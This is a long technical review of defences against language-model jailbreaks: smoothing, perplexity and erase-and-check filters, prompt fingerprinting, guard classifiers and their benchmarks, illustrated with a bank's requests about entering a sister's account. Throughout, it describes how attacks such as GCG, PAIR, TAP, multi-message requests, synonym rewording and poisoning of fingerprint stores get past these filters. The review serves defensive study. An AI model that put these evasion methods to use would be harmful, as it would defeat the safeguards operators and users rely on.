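Self-denoised smoothing hides some of the words in each copy of the input and asks the model to fill them in. The model then processes the repaired copies, and a vote over the results decides the outcome. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) introduced the method for classification, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) added tests against jailbreaks, with noise levels from 5% to 30%, and reported an improvement. The formal guarantees apply only to classification. For jailbreaks, the method depends on the repair restoring the user's meaning but not the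 attack.

Semantic smoothing rewrites the prompt instead of adding noise to it. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, use seven kinds of rewrite: correcting spelling, changing verb tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. A small network chooses which to apply to each prompt. During training, it is rewarded when the model refuses an attack or answers an ordinary question correctly. The model then answers each rewritten copy and the system takes a vote, as in SmoothLLM.

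Ji and colleagues reported better protection than earlier methods against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, another automated attack, with little loss of quality. Correcting the spelling, for instance, destroys most of a GCG suffix. They also hope that summarising a readable jailbreak will remove the invented story around its request. In their example, though, the summary of a prompt about mail fraud keeps both the story and the request for instructions. A shorter, blunter version may still be easier for the model to refuse, but a faithful rewrite of Request B makes the same request as the original.

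These methods also need extra model calls to rewrite prompts or judge answers. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that a second model used for this work may need defending too.

### The 2026 audit

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested these defences on jailbreaks with no machine-made suffix. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. Many used role-play or a hypothetical scenario. They ran the prompts on six open-weight models. An automated judge labelled the answers, and three people checked a sample of the labels.

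Before looking at the results, Pratap and colleagues wrote down what each defence should do if its assumption failed. Erase-and-check, for example, should give the same result however much of the prompt it deleted. The predictions for SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing were easy to meet, because any attack success rate at or above the undefended rate would fit.

The audit contains 13,800 records, but that overstates the evidence on single messages. A separate test of a conversation monitor supplied 6,000 of them, and many of the others apply different settings to the same combinations of prompt and model. These were the attack success rates for single messages, in per cent:

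| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised | Semantic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo-3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

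None of the defences gave consistent protection. The perplexity filter flagged no prompts at any of its five thresholds, which fits Alon and Kamfonas's failure to catch handwritten jailbreaks. Erase-and-check gave a mean of 13.16% whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, so the attack evidently didn't depend on a suffix.

Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence. A defence could not improve on that, so all the evidence about whether these methods help comes from Phi-4 and Granite. The prompts had circulated publicly, and developers may have trained some of the models to refuse them. Refusing all 100 doesn't mean that a model is safe. When attackers spread a request over four messages in the monitor test, all six models complied in some conversations.

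Pratap and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to the defences, so the failures are stronger evidence that the filters are weak. For the same reason, the low rates in the table may not hold against someone who tries to get around the filters.

### Did the defences backfire?

Pratap and colleagues argue that defences can make a model less safe. Of the 30 combinations of model and defence, 11 had a higher attack success rate than the same model with no defence. The largest increase was for Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, from 24% to 38%. By their statistical test, a difference at least that large would have a probability of about 0.03 if the defence had no effect.

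The perplexity column gives a reason to doubt this. The perplexity filter flagged nothing and changed nothing, so it couldn't have affected the model's answers, yet Phi-4's rate fell from 24% to 11% under it. The same test, applied to 24 and 11 successes out of 100, gives a probability of about 0.016. By that standard, the evidence that this filter protected Phi-4 is stronger than the evidence that SmoothLLM harmed it.

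Run-to-run variation is the obvious explanation. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. The audit doesn't show how large this effect is, because it used only one undefended answer for each combination of prompt and model. The paper also reports no repeat runs, random seeds or temperature, the setting that controls how much the model's choices vary.

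The figures hint that the answers or their labels varied between thresholds. The perplexity test has 500 records per model, from 100 prompts at five thresholds. If the filter had scored the same labelled answers at all five thresholds, the number of successes for each model would be a multiple of five, but DeepSeek's 1.2% is 6 out of 500.

Another possible explanation is that the filter did block some prompts. The paper reports that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered 803 records but doesn't make clear what happened to them. Blocking could explain why Phi-4's rate fell, but not why Gemma's rose from 0% to 5%.

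Erase-and-check raises a similar problem. As Kumar and colleagues designed it, the method only labels prompts, so it can stop an answer but not cause one. But the audit reports increases for Gemma, DeepSeek and OLMo. With the two increases under the perplexity filter, that makes five of the 11 cases in which the defence should have had no way to do harm. These increases may be due to random variation, or to something in the audit's version of the method that isn't in the published design.

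The methods in the other six cases change the prompt, so they could do harm. Pratap and colleagues suggest that scrambled characters disrupt the surface wording that a model has learned to refuse. If so, changing more characters should make Phi-4 worse at refusing, but they didn't test this. Paraphrasing could also turn a request into a form that the model hasn't learned to refuse. Pratap and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons either, and a probability of 0.03 is not very surprising among 30 comparisons.

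SmoothLLM's majority vote can also raise or lower an attack success rate, even if the scrambling has no effect. If a model answers a forbidden request 80% of the time, a majority vote over ten unaltered copies will let it through about 97% of the time, while a request that succeeds 30% of the time will get through only about 5% of the time. To separate the effect of the vote from that of the scrambling, the audit would have needed a test with ten unaltered copies and the same vote, as well as several undefended runs.

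The fall in Granite's rate from 56% to 28% under self-denoised smoothing does look too large for this kind of variation. It is about twice the shift that Phi-4 showed under the silent perplexity filter. Hiding 30% of the words may have removed enough of the role-play to lower the rate. But Phi-4's rate rose by 12 points under the same method, and a bank couldn't know in advance whether its own model's rate would rise or fall.

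So the audit doesn't establish that these defences backfire. The means, which range from 10.66% to 16.00%, are also too close together to rank the methods, since even the filter that flagged nothing moved the mean by 1.8 points. The differences between models are much larger. A bank would do better using Qwen with no defence than Granite with any of these, at least against these 100 prompts.

### Where the filters are still useful

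These methods still suit text that a program has generated without regard to readability. A perplexity filter needs the least extra computation, because a model already computes the probabilities when it reads a prompt. Alon and Kamfonas suggest that it might also catch encrypted messages, but they didn't test this. A bank should send flagged messages to a slower check rather than refuse them, since a customer's typing mistake can look much like an attack.

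Erase-and-check is worth adding to a safety filter that already recognises forbidden requests if attackers might attach a short suffix to confuse it. SmoothLLM and its successors are harder to justify for a customer service chat, because they multiply the computation needed for every answer and mainly protect against an attack that few customers will attempt.

The man who wants to get into his sister's account writes ordinary English. Requests A, B and C contain no gibberish to detect and no suffix to delete, and they still work when mistyped or paraphrased. Even if a bank had already refused Request A, these filters would not help it recognise Request C, which differs from Request A by one word.

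## Prompt fingerprinting: recognising a known request in new words

A bank that has refused a request can store a prompt fingerprint of it and compare the fingerprints of later messages with those it has stored. Fingerprints are compact, so a program can search many thousands of them quickly. Some match only identical text, while others match any text with a similar meaning. The looser ones catch more rewritten requests but also flag more innocent messages.

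A prompt fingerprint identifies only the text that went into the model, but researchers also use the word "fingerprint" for other things. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a way to trace where a model came from by sending it specially built prompts and comparing its responses with those of a known model. With 300 or more prompts, the method recognised about 95% of the related models and raised no false alarms. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, use the word for the shape of a whole conversation.

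### Hashes and shared words

The strictest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, and two different texts practically never share one. Changing even one letter produces an unrelated hash, so Requests A, B and C all have different hashes, and comparing them doesn't reveal that A and C are nearly the same sentence. Hashes work best against jailbreaks that people copy from a forum and paste unchanged.

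To recognise Request C, a program can compare the words in the two texts. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of words that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Requests A and C share 11 of 13 words, which gives 0.85. A and B share only 2 of 22 words, "my" and "her", which gives 0.09. The program counts "sister" and "sister's" as different words.

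Comparing single words ignores word order, so programs often compare overlapping sequences of words, such as "how can I" and "can I get". Requests A and C share nine of their 11 distinct three-word sequences, a similarity of 0.82. The similarity is high because the changed word comes last, so it affects only one sequence in each request. Replacing "bank" with "savings" in the middle of Request A would change three sequences and lower the similarity to 0.54. A and B have no three-word sequences in common.

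Comparing a message with every set of words in a large store takes time, so programs often estimate the similarity with a method called MinHash. The program gives every word a random-looking number and records the lowest number in each text. Each of the 13 different words across A and C is equally likely to have the lowest number. If that word is one of the 11 that both requests contain, the two recorded numbers match, so the chance of a match is 11/13, the same as the Jaccard similarity. If the program repeats this with 100 different numberings, about 85 pairs of recorded numbers should match for A and C, and about nine for A and B.

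SimHash is a locality-sensitive hash, so similar items tend to get similar hashes. *LPDetective* (Luo, Shen and Wu, 2025) uses a version that lists an item's features as ones and zeros. For a sentence, the features could be the words it contains. The program gives every word a random weight, adds up the weights of the words present, and writes a 1 if the total is zero or more and a 0 otherwise. It repeats this with new weights for each bit of the hash, which might have 64 bits.

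If θ is the angle between two texts' lists of features, each bit has a θ/180° chance of differing. The angle between A and C is about 24°, so around eight of their 64 bits should differ. The angle between A and B is about 80°, so about 29 bits should differ. Two texts with no words in common should differ in 32, so SimHash barely distinguishes Request B from an unrelated message.

Innocent messages can score much higher than Request B. "How can I get into my own bank account without my card?" shares nine of 14 words with Request A, a score of 0.64. If the bank lowered its threshold to 0.09 to catch Request B, it would also flag this customer and probably most others who asked about their accounts.

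### Written rules

Analysts who study malicious software describe it in a rule language called YARA, and NOVA, an open-source program, applies a similar format to prompts. A rule can search for keywords, compare meanings using a similarity threshold, and put a question to a language model. Nova Framework's *Nova Rules Collection* includes a template that combines all three tests. Adapted to the bank, it might look like this:

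```
rule SomeoneElsesAccount
{
    meta:
        description = "Access to another person's account"
    keywords:
        $secret = /without (her|him|them) (knowing|noticing)/i
    semantics:
        $access = "getting into another person's bank account" (0.6)
    llm:
        $check = "Does the user want to enter someone else's account?" (0.7)
    condition:
        keywords.$secret or semantics.$access or llm.$check
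}
```

The keyword line catches Requests A and C because its author thought of both verbs. It misses "behind her back" and, like any deny-list, flags the customer reporting the misuse of her sister's card. The other two lines might catch Request B. The condition joins the three tests with "or", so any one match flags a message, and the rule produces the false alarms of all three. Using "and" would reduce false alarms, but Request B would pass because it fails the keyword test.

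Staff can read a written rule and see why it flagged a customer. Ozmen and Majumdar say that tools like Nova can combine several kinds of filter with an acceptable balance of speed and accuracy, but that such filters often generalise poorly to unseen data.

### Embeddings and the choice of threshold

An embedding can represent a whole text as a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A program usually compares two embeddings, a and b, by cosine similarity:

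cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Embeddings can put "bank account" near "banking app" although the phrases share no words, so they have a better chance of recognising Request B.

The table compares five messages with Request A. The word overlaps and expected SimHash differences come from the formulas above, but the cosine values are illustrative, since real ones depend on the embedding model.

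| Message | Word overlap | SimHash bits that differ, of 64 | Cosine (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request C | 0.85 | 8 | 0.97 |
| Request B | 0.09 | 29 | 0.72 |
| "How can I get into my own bank account without my card?" | 0.64 | 14 | 0.80 |
| "Someone used my sister's card without her knowing, what should she do?" | 0.26 | 23 | 0.74 |
| "What time does the branch open?" | 0 | 32 | 0.25 |

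With a threshold of 0.9, the program catches Request C and doesn't flag the innocent customers. To catch Request B, the bank must lower the threshold to about 0.7, and then the program also flags the customer without his card and the one reporting a fraud. Their messages, like Request A, are about getting into accounts, and cosine similarity doesn't separate the subject of a message from its purpose. If the bank added Request B to the store, the program would catch close copies of it at a high threshold, but an innocent brother might send one of those copies.

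In a larger test, *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) stored the embeddings of 13,811 unsafe English prompts and flagged any message whose similarity to the closest stored prompt was above a threshold. The threshold was chosen to keep false positives at or below 1%. This method caught 91.9% of the unsafe prompts in a collection made up mostly of standard jailbreak templates, but only 3.3% in a collection with more varied requests. Translating the templates into Russian, Chinese or Arabic reduced detection much less, to between 78.5% and 87.7%.

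A bigger store does not solve this, because each new entry is another one that a safe prompt can resemble. In another test, without the 1% limit, a quarter of the store caught 94.8% of unsafe English prompts and flagged 63.2% of safe ones. The full store caught 98.1% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 80.1% of the safe ones.

Alanova and colleagues also report that the filter reduced successful jailbreaks on this last collection by an average of 96.2%. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that it caught only about a quarter of the collection's unsafe prompts at the 1% limit. The larger figure probably comes from a looser threshold that would block many ordinary users.

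*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports the same trade-off for a program that links similar queries. Thresholds of 90% to 95% missed related attacks, those of 60% to 70% linked unrelated messages, and 80% gave the best balance. A bank couldn't simply copy that figure, because the right threshold depends on its embedding model and what its customers usually write.

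### Fingerprints of image queries

Fingerprints had already protected image classifiers, another kind of AI system. An attacker may want to alter a picture so that a classifier mistakes one object for another but a person notices no change. If he can't see inside the model, he can send it thousands of slightly different versions of the picture and use each answer to choose the next change.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) detects these attacks by looking for near-copies among the queries. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values. Blacklight rounds the values, puts them in a row and takes every run of 20 neighbours, which makes 3,053 overlapping runs. It hashes each run together with a secret random value, sorts the hashes numerically and keeps the top 50. If more than 25 of them match those of an earlier picture, it rejects the query. This is similar to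 comparing word sequences with MinHash, and Li and colleagues note that programs had already used such fingerprints to find plagiarism and spam.

Blacklight detected every attack in its main tests, usually within the first few queries. For four of the five attack methods, it caught at least 95% of individual queries, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. None of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries when Blacklight rejected the queries it detected. An attacker could send only the queries that got through each day and then wait for the fingerprint store to reset, but the fastest method would then have taken about three years.

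These results didn't hold up against attackers who adapted. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) tested improved attacks on Blacklight and three similar defences. Attack success rates, which had been close to 0% for the best of the four, rose to almost 100% for all of them.

Language is harder still to fingerprint. The attacker in Li and colleagues' tests had to keep his picture close to the original, because a visibly different one would have defeated his purpose, so he had to send many near-copies. A person who wants to get into his sister's account has no reason to keep the wording of Request A, and after one refusal he can try a completely different sentence. Li and colleagues left language to future work.

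### Finding repeated prompts in chat logs

Some users send many near-identical messages because a script writes them. Luo and colleagues built LPDetective to find such scripts, which waste a chatbot's computing power. It works out the scripts' templates from the logs, so it doesn't need a list of known prompts.

LPDetective first groups messages by technical features of the sender, which it compresses with SimHash. Within each group, it measures the edit distance between messages, which is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. It divides this distance by the length of the longer message. It then clusters the closest messages, keeps the text they share and puts a wildcard where they differ. In one example, a script asked for lists of phrasal verbs with a different number and letter each time. LPDetective extracted the template ".* phrasal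 verbs with .* different from the above searched", where each ".*" stands for any text.

Turning "knowing" into "noticing" takes four edits, and Request C has 65 characters, so the distance between A and C is 4/65, or about 0.06. If LPDetective clustered them, the template would be "How can I get into my sister's bank account without her .*". This template would match the same request with any other ending, but not Request B.

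Luo and colleagues tested LPDetective on 118,000 messages that Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant, received on one day in March 2024. Bing's existing rules, which use evidence such as mouse movements and the reputation of an internet address, classified about 28% of the messages as scripted. LPDetective flagged 93.4% of these scripted messages, and 94.6% of all the messages it flagged were scripted. It took about 0.3 seconds per 1,000 messages. The test measures agreement with Bing's rules, so any mistakes in those rules would affect the figures.

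Most of the common templates asked for harmless things, such as translations or shorter paragraphs. A match means that a program probably wrote the message, which may be a reason to limit the sender's traffic, but it doesn't show whether the request is forbidden. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that LPDetective may be slow to recognise new patterns because it learns from past conversations.

### Expanding one attack into many

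A defender who has seen only one example of an attack can ask a language model to write others like it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried this with six jailbreak methods. They gave a model an observed jailbreak and had it write others in the same style but with different forbidden goals, making 1,000 attempts per method. They used the results to build or train five defences.

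One defence had a language model write search patterns, much like the keyword line of a Nova rule. Given one example of each attack method, it cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 15-fold. Another defence trained a simple classifier on embeddings. Both became noticeably less effective when attackers altered their methods, for example by changing the code that disguised a request. The best defence was a retrained guard model, a separate model that judges whether a prompt breaks a policy. It cut success rates more than 240-fold for similar attacks and more than 15-fold for altered ones.

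These experiments protected models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact reductions are weak evidence about current systems. The method also keeps Request A's disguise and changes its forbidden goal, whereas the bank wants to keep the goal and change the wording. The bank could instead ask a model for 1,000 rewordings of Request A. Some would probably resemble Request B, and the bank would have to decide whether to keep them.

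Later papers look for ways to keep defences up to date after deployment. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that attackers learn from every failed attempt, while defences usually learn nothing from the attacks they receive. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) questions whether storing past attacks solves this, because a system must meet an attack before it can store it, and such stores recognise variants poorly.

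### GuardrailAgent

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to deal with both problems. It keeps two stores for checking prompts. The first contains about 2,400 jailbreak prompts from public collections. The second contains summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks, each describing an attack strategy in general terms. A third store, of about 900 model answers to jailbreaks, helps it check the model's replies.

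GuardrailAgent first compares a new prompt with the three most similar prompts in the first store. If the new prompt is close enough to them, GuardrailAgent refuses the request. Otherwise, a language model compares the prompt with the strategy summaries. If the prompt passes, it goes to the protected model, and a further check examines the answer. If that check finds a jailbreak, GuardrailAgent adds the prompt to the first store.

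With the open model ChatGLM3-6B as the target, GuardrailAgent's input checks caught 93.1% of jailbreak prompts, while Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, caught 67.6%. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, and Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 0.1%. If 100 of the bank's 1,000,000 requests were malicious, as before, GuardrailAgent would raise about 93 true alarms and 16,000 false ones.

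The rate at a bank may be even higher than 1.6%. ChatGPT wrote most of the harmless prompts in the test, and many were easy cases, such as asking a professor for more time on homework. The test didn't focus on innocent questions that resemble forbidden ones, which are the main difficulty with Request B.

GuardrailAgent's 93.1% detection rate has a similar weakness, because it mostly measures how well the system recognises known kinds of attack. The prompt store includes prompts made by GCG and PAIR, two of the attacks in the test, and the strategy store describes several of the others.

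To see how it learns, Chang and colleagues started again with no outside material and relied only on feedback from checked answers. The input detection rate began at 3.3% and averaged 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. Attacks built on fixed templates were the easiest to learn, and detection was close to 100% after a few examples. Feedback helped much less against PAIR and a similar attack, TAP, because their repeatedly reworded prompts have less in common.

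PAIR and TAP were also among the harder attacks for the complete system. Even with its check on answers, it caught 70.0% to 76.9% of PAIR prompts and 78.1% to 90.6% of TAP prompts, depending on the target model. The rewording in these attacks is closer to how a person would reword Request A than a fixed template is.

GuardrailAgent's input check takes 6.8 seconds on average, most of it spent waiting for an outside language model. A request that passes both the input and answer checks costs about $0.009, or $9,000 for a million ordinary requests. Many customers would notice the delay, so a bank might run a faster filter first and send only doubtful messages to GuardrailAgent.

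The protected models are a further reason for caution. Chang and colleagues used ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, all from 2023, and chose models with weak protections of their own to make the effect of GuardrailAgent easier to see. But an automated attack can stop rewording a prompt as soon as a weakly protected model answers. Against a current model, it might have to keep rewording for longer, and the resulting prompts could be harder to recognise.

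### The paraphrase test

Chang and colleagues also tested GuardrailAgent on prompts reworded to evade it. They took 1,440 jailbreak prompts and had a language model replace words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds. After each round they measured how similar the prompt was to those in the store, and stopped once the similarity score fell below the threshold. An attacker who could find out the prompt's score could do the same.

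Of the 1,440 reworded prompts, 232 (16.1%) got past the prompt store. The strategy check stopped 184 of these, so 48 (3.3% of the total) passed both input checks. Of those 48, 20 obtained a forbidden answer.

The original prompts had done better, with 6.9% passing both checks. Chang and colleagues suggest that avoiding known wording may also have weakened the features that make a jailbreak effective. That could explain the smaller number of forbidden answers, but it explains the input-check results less convincingly. The roughly 99 original prompts that passed were already below the similarity threshold and should have needed little or no rewording, yet only 48 prompts passed afterwards. The strategy check relies on a language model, whose judgements can vary from run to run, and the paper reports no repeat runs of this test.

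The result shows that swapping synonyms is a poor way to evade this system. But the test reworded prompts only until they got past the prompt store. An attacker who kept rewording until a prompt passed both checks and still obtained an answer would probably do better. Swapping synonyms also tends to preserve a prompt's structure, including any role-play or invented story, so the strategy check still has something to recognise. Request B is a short, plain question with no jailbreak strategy, and there may be nothing in either store that resembles it.

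### Sharing fingerprints

A fingerprint is more useful if one service can warn others about an attack it has detected. But prompts may contain private information, especially if a filter has flagged an innocent customer by mistake. In *BinaryShield*, Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) consider a company such as Microsoft, their employer, whose services can't freely share customers' prompts with each other.

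An ordinary hash hides the text but matches only exact copies, and an outsider can still uncover the text by hashing likely sentences until one matches. Embeddings can match reworded text, but researchers have reconstructed text from them. BinaryShield therefore removes information in stages. It first replaces names, account numbers and similar details with placeholders, then computes an embedding. It keeps only one bit for each number in the embedding, 1 if positive and 0 otherwise. Finally, it flips some bits at random.

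The program keeps each bit with probability eᵅ / (eᵅ + 1) and flips it otherwise, so a lower α gives more privacy. If α is 2, each bit has an 88% chance of being kept and a 12% chance of being flipped. If two services receive the same prompt and each makes a 1,000-bit fingerprint, the random flips will make the two fingerprints differ in about 210 places. Fingerprints of unrelated prompts typically differ in about 500 places, so the match is still clear. For a rewritten request, the number of differences would be somewhere in between, making the request harder to recognise.

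BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. In a larger test meant to resemble a company's traffic, BinaryShield matched related attacks with 79.2% accuracy, about 93% of the accuracy the same search achieved without the privacy measures. Fingerprints from different services are comparable only if all the services use the same embedding model.

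Separate organisations can share written rules. The security firm dogesec puts Nova rules inside records in STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about threats. The firm reasons that a rule preserves the method for recognising an attack, whereas a copied phrase matches only that phrase. A bank can read such a rule and test it before use, but it can't read a BinaryShield fingerprint, so it has to trust the service that sent it. With either method, one organisation's mistake can cause false alarms at all the others.

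### Poisoning the store

A store that updates itself is open to poisoning, in which an attacker plants entries that cause the filter to make mistakes. If an attacker gets an ordinary banking question into a store of known attacks, the filter will start refusing customers who ask something similar. Some systems also keep examples of harmless messages to reduce false alarms. An attacker who plants a forbidden request among those may get the filter to accept it.

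An attacker can do a lot of damage with a few well-placed entries. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) reports that embeddings planted at the centres of a database's clusters, amounting to 1% of the database, corrupted searches for the nearest match. The experiments used general databases rather than stores of prompts, but a fingerprint filter depends on the same kind of search.

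Unsuitable entries got into GuardrailAgent's store from public sources without any attacker's involvement. One false alarm came from a harmless request for a one-day itinerary in Rome, which resembled an itinerary prompt in a public jailbreak collection. GuardrailAgent finds such collections automatically by searching their titles and ranking them by likes and downloads. An attacker could try to get entries into the store by publishing a collection with "jailbreak" in the title and making it popular.

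As a precaution, the system in *From static to adaptive* (2025) holds new examples in a short-term memory that the filter doesn't search, and moves only new kinds of attack and high-quality examples to the permanent store. A bank could also compare each proposed fingerprint with a few thousand ordinary messages from its own customers and reject any that matched too many. The same check would probably keep an itinerary prompt out of a travel firm's store. But it might also keep Request B out of the bank's store if the threshold were loose enough to catch rewordings, because customers send similar messages for innocent reasons.

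## Classifying intent with a separate model

A program that has stored Request A can still miss Request B, because fingerprinting only compares a message with stored examples. A guard model is trained on many labelled requests to tell forbidden ones from acceptable ones. It can then judge a message that isn't close to any of those examples. Most guard models do intent classification, which means they put a request in a category such as "forbidden" without first stating in words what the user wants.

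### From a written policy to a decision

The bank already has a rule against helping anyone get into another person's account, but one sentence isn't enough to train a model. Staff would first split the rule into categories of forbidden and acceptable requests. Forbidden categories might include getting past the telephone checks and hiding a login from the account's owner, while acceptable ones might include authorising a relative, reporting a stolen card and recovering one's own account.

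The acceptable categories keep the guard from treating every question about accounts as an attack. The customer who wants to get into his own account without his card writes almost the same sentence as Request A. If the training examples label his message acceptable and Request A forbidden, the guard has to learn to distinguish them by whose account it is.

Staff then need many examples in each category. They can label real messages by hand or have a language model write new ones, which is faster and can cover requests that no customer has made yet. Training on these examples produces a model that gives each message a number z, called a logit. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

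score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives 0.95 and a logit of −3 gives 0.05. Forbidden requests are usually far more common in training data than in a bank's traffic, so the score is not the chance that a customer is malicious.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. Suppose the guard scores Requests A and C at 0.98, Request B at 0.70, and the customer reporting the misuse of her sister's card at 0.20. A threshold of 0.9 stops A and C, and lowering it to 0.5 also stops B. The bank could also use both thresholds, in which case the assistant would refuse requests above 0.9 and, for those between 0.5 and 0.9, would only explain how the sister can authorise someone.

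Developers usually choose a threshold by deciding how many false positives they can accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed false positives on at most 5% of single-message requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations.

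### Training on rewritten requests

Developers prepare a guard for reworded inputs by adding altered copies of each training example, with the same label. Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased their examples, changed the developer's instructions around them, applied known jailbreak techniques such as role-play, and combined these changes.

If the bank stored 1,000 rewordings of Request A as fingerprints, each would catch only messages close to it. A guard trained on the same 1,000 can learn that in all of them the account belongs to someone else and the user wants to get into it himself. Both facts stay the same when the request is translated into Russian or retold as a story about two sisters.

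A copy should keep its label only if it is still a request for the same thing. Sharma and colleagues checked this for their test prompts by giving the original and the altered version to a model without safety training. If the two answers didn't overlap enough, they discarded the altered prompt. This is a rough practical test, although it can't distinguish between the two brothers who might send Request B, because they would get identical answers.

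Sharma and colleagues found that, at a fixed false positive rate, detection generally improved as they added more kinds of alteration. Larger models and more training data also helped. They then tested the guarded system on 5,681 attacks that used alterations absent from the training data, and it refused over 95% of them. So the guard had learned more than the specific alterations it was trained on. But Anthropic's own staff chose the new alterations, and an outside attacker may think of one that is less like the training data.

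### Four kinds of guard model

The smallest guards are encoder classifiers, which read a text and produce a score rather than more text. Meta's Prompt Guard, for example, has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A bank can run it on every message with almost no delay, but has to collect new examples and retrain it when the policy changes.

A fine-tuned language model is larger and interprets text better. Meta fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters to make the original Llama Guard, which outputs both a verdict and the category of harm. *UniGuard* (2026) lists Llama Guard 3, with eight billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard, with as few as 0.6 billion, among the guards in wide use. Some guards, such as GuardReasoner, generate written reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes longer.

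Other guards read the policy at run time. The bank puts its rules in the guard's prompt with the customer's message, and changes the policy by editing the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. This is convenient, but the guard must process the policy with every request and may also reason about it at length. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with a larger model given either written instructions alone or instructions with examples. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run.

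Editing the policy can also have unintended effects. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a guard that applies a written policy without retraining. In one example, the guard overrules a "safe" label on an answer recommending cinnamon and raw eggs for blood sugar, because the policy forbids presenting false information as fact. That is a fair reading of the rule, but a firm that wrote it to prevent public panic might not expect it to cover this answer. A bank should rerun its false positive tests after every edit.

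Probes are the guards that need the least computation. As the main model processes a token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a logit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that uses all of them needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations, or 21,000 times as many. However, a probe needs access to the main model's activations, so a bank that rents its model over the internet can't add one itself.

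| Kind of guard | Example | Cost and delay | To change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder | Prompt Guard | Little memory, negligible delay | Collect examples and retrain |
| Fine-tuned language model | Llama Guard | A second model reads each message, and reasoning adds delay | Collect examples and retrain a larger model |
| Policy read at run time | gpt-oss-safeguard | A second model reads the policy and the message, and often reasons | Edit the text and test again |
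| Activation probe | Anthropic's 2026 system | Almost none | Collect examples and retrain a very small model |

### An independent comparison

In June 2025, Xunguang Wang, Zhenlan Ji and colleagues tested nine defences against nine attacks. Their paper is titled *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), like the one on prompt injection, but covers guards against jailbreaks. They measured security, delay, memory and false positives. Their main test used the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the protected model.

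The pass rate in the table is the share of attack prompts that a guard let through. The attack success rate also requires the model to give a harmful answer that another model, GPT-4o, scored five out of five. All figures are percentages. All four guards checked only the prompt.

| Guard | Pass rate, public jailbreaks | Pass rate, TAP | Pass rate, Bengali | Mean pass rate, nine attacks | Mean attack success rate |
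|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 23.7 |
| Prompt Guard | 0 | 94 | 100 | 59.7 | 16.3 |
| Llama Guard | 56.3 | 46 | 95.2 | 70.4 | 22.7 |
| WildGuard | 3.3 | 6 | 79.7 | 35.2 | 14.3 |
| GuardReasoner | 0.9 | 7 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 13.5 |

Prompt Guard caught all 1,000 jailbreaks that Wang and colleagues took from public forums, probably because its training data included similar ones. But it let through 94% of the prompts from TAP, an attack that automatically rewords prompts. WildGuard and GuardReasoner, which are fine-tuned language models, caught more than 90% of the TAP prompts. The original Llama Guard did worse than those two, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. What the developers trained each guard to look for probably matters too.

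Attack success rates differ less than pass rates because Llama 3 refused many of the prompts that the guards missed. Even GuardReasoner lowered the mean success rate only from 23.7% to 13.5%. About ten of the 13.5 points come from one attack, X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several messages and succeeded 92% of the time.

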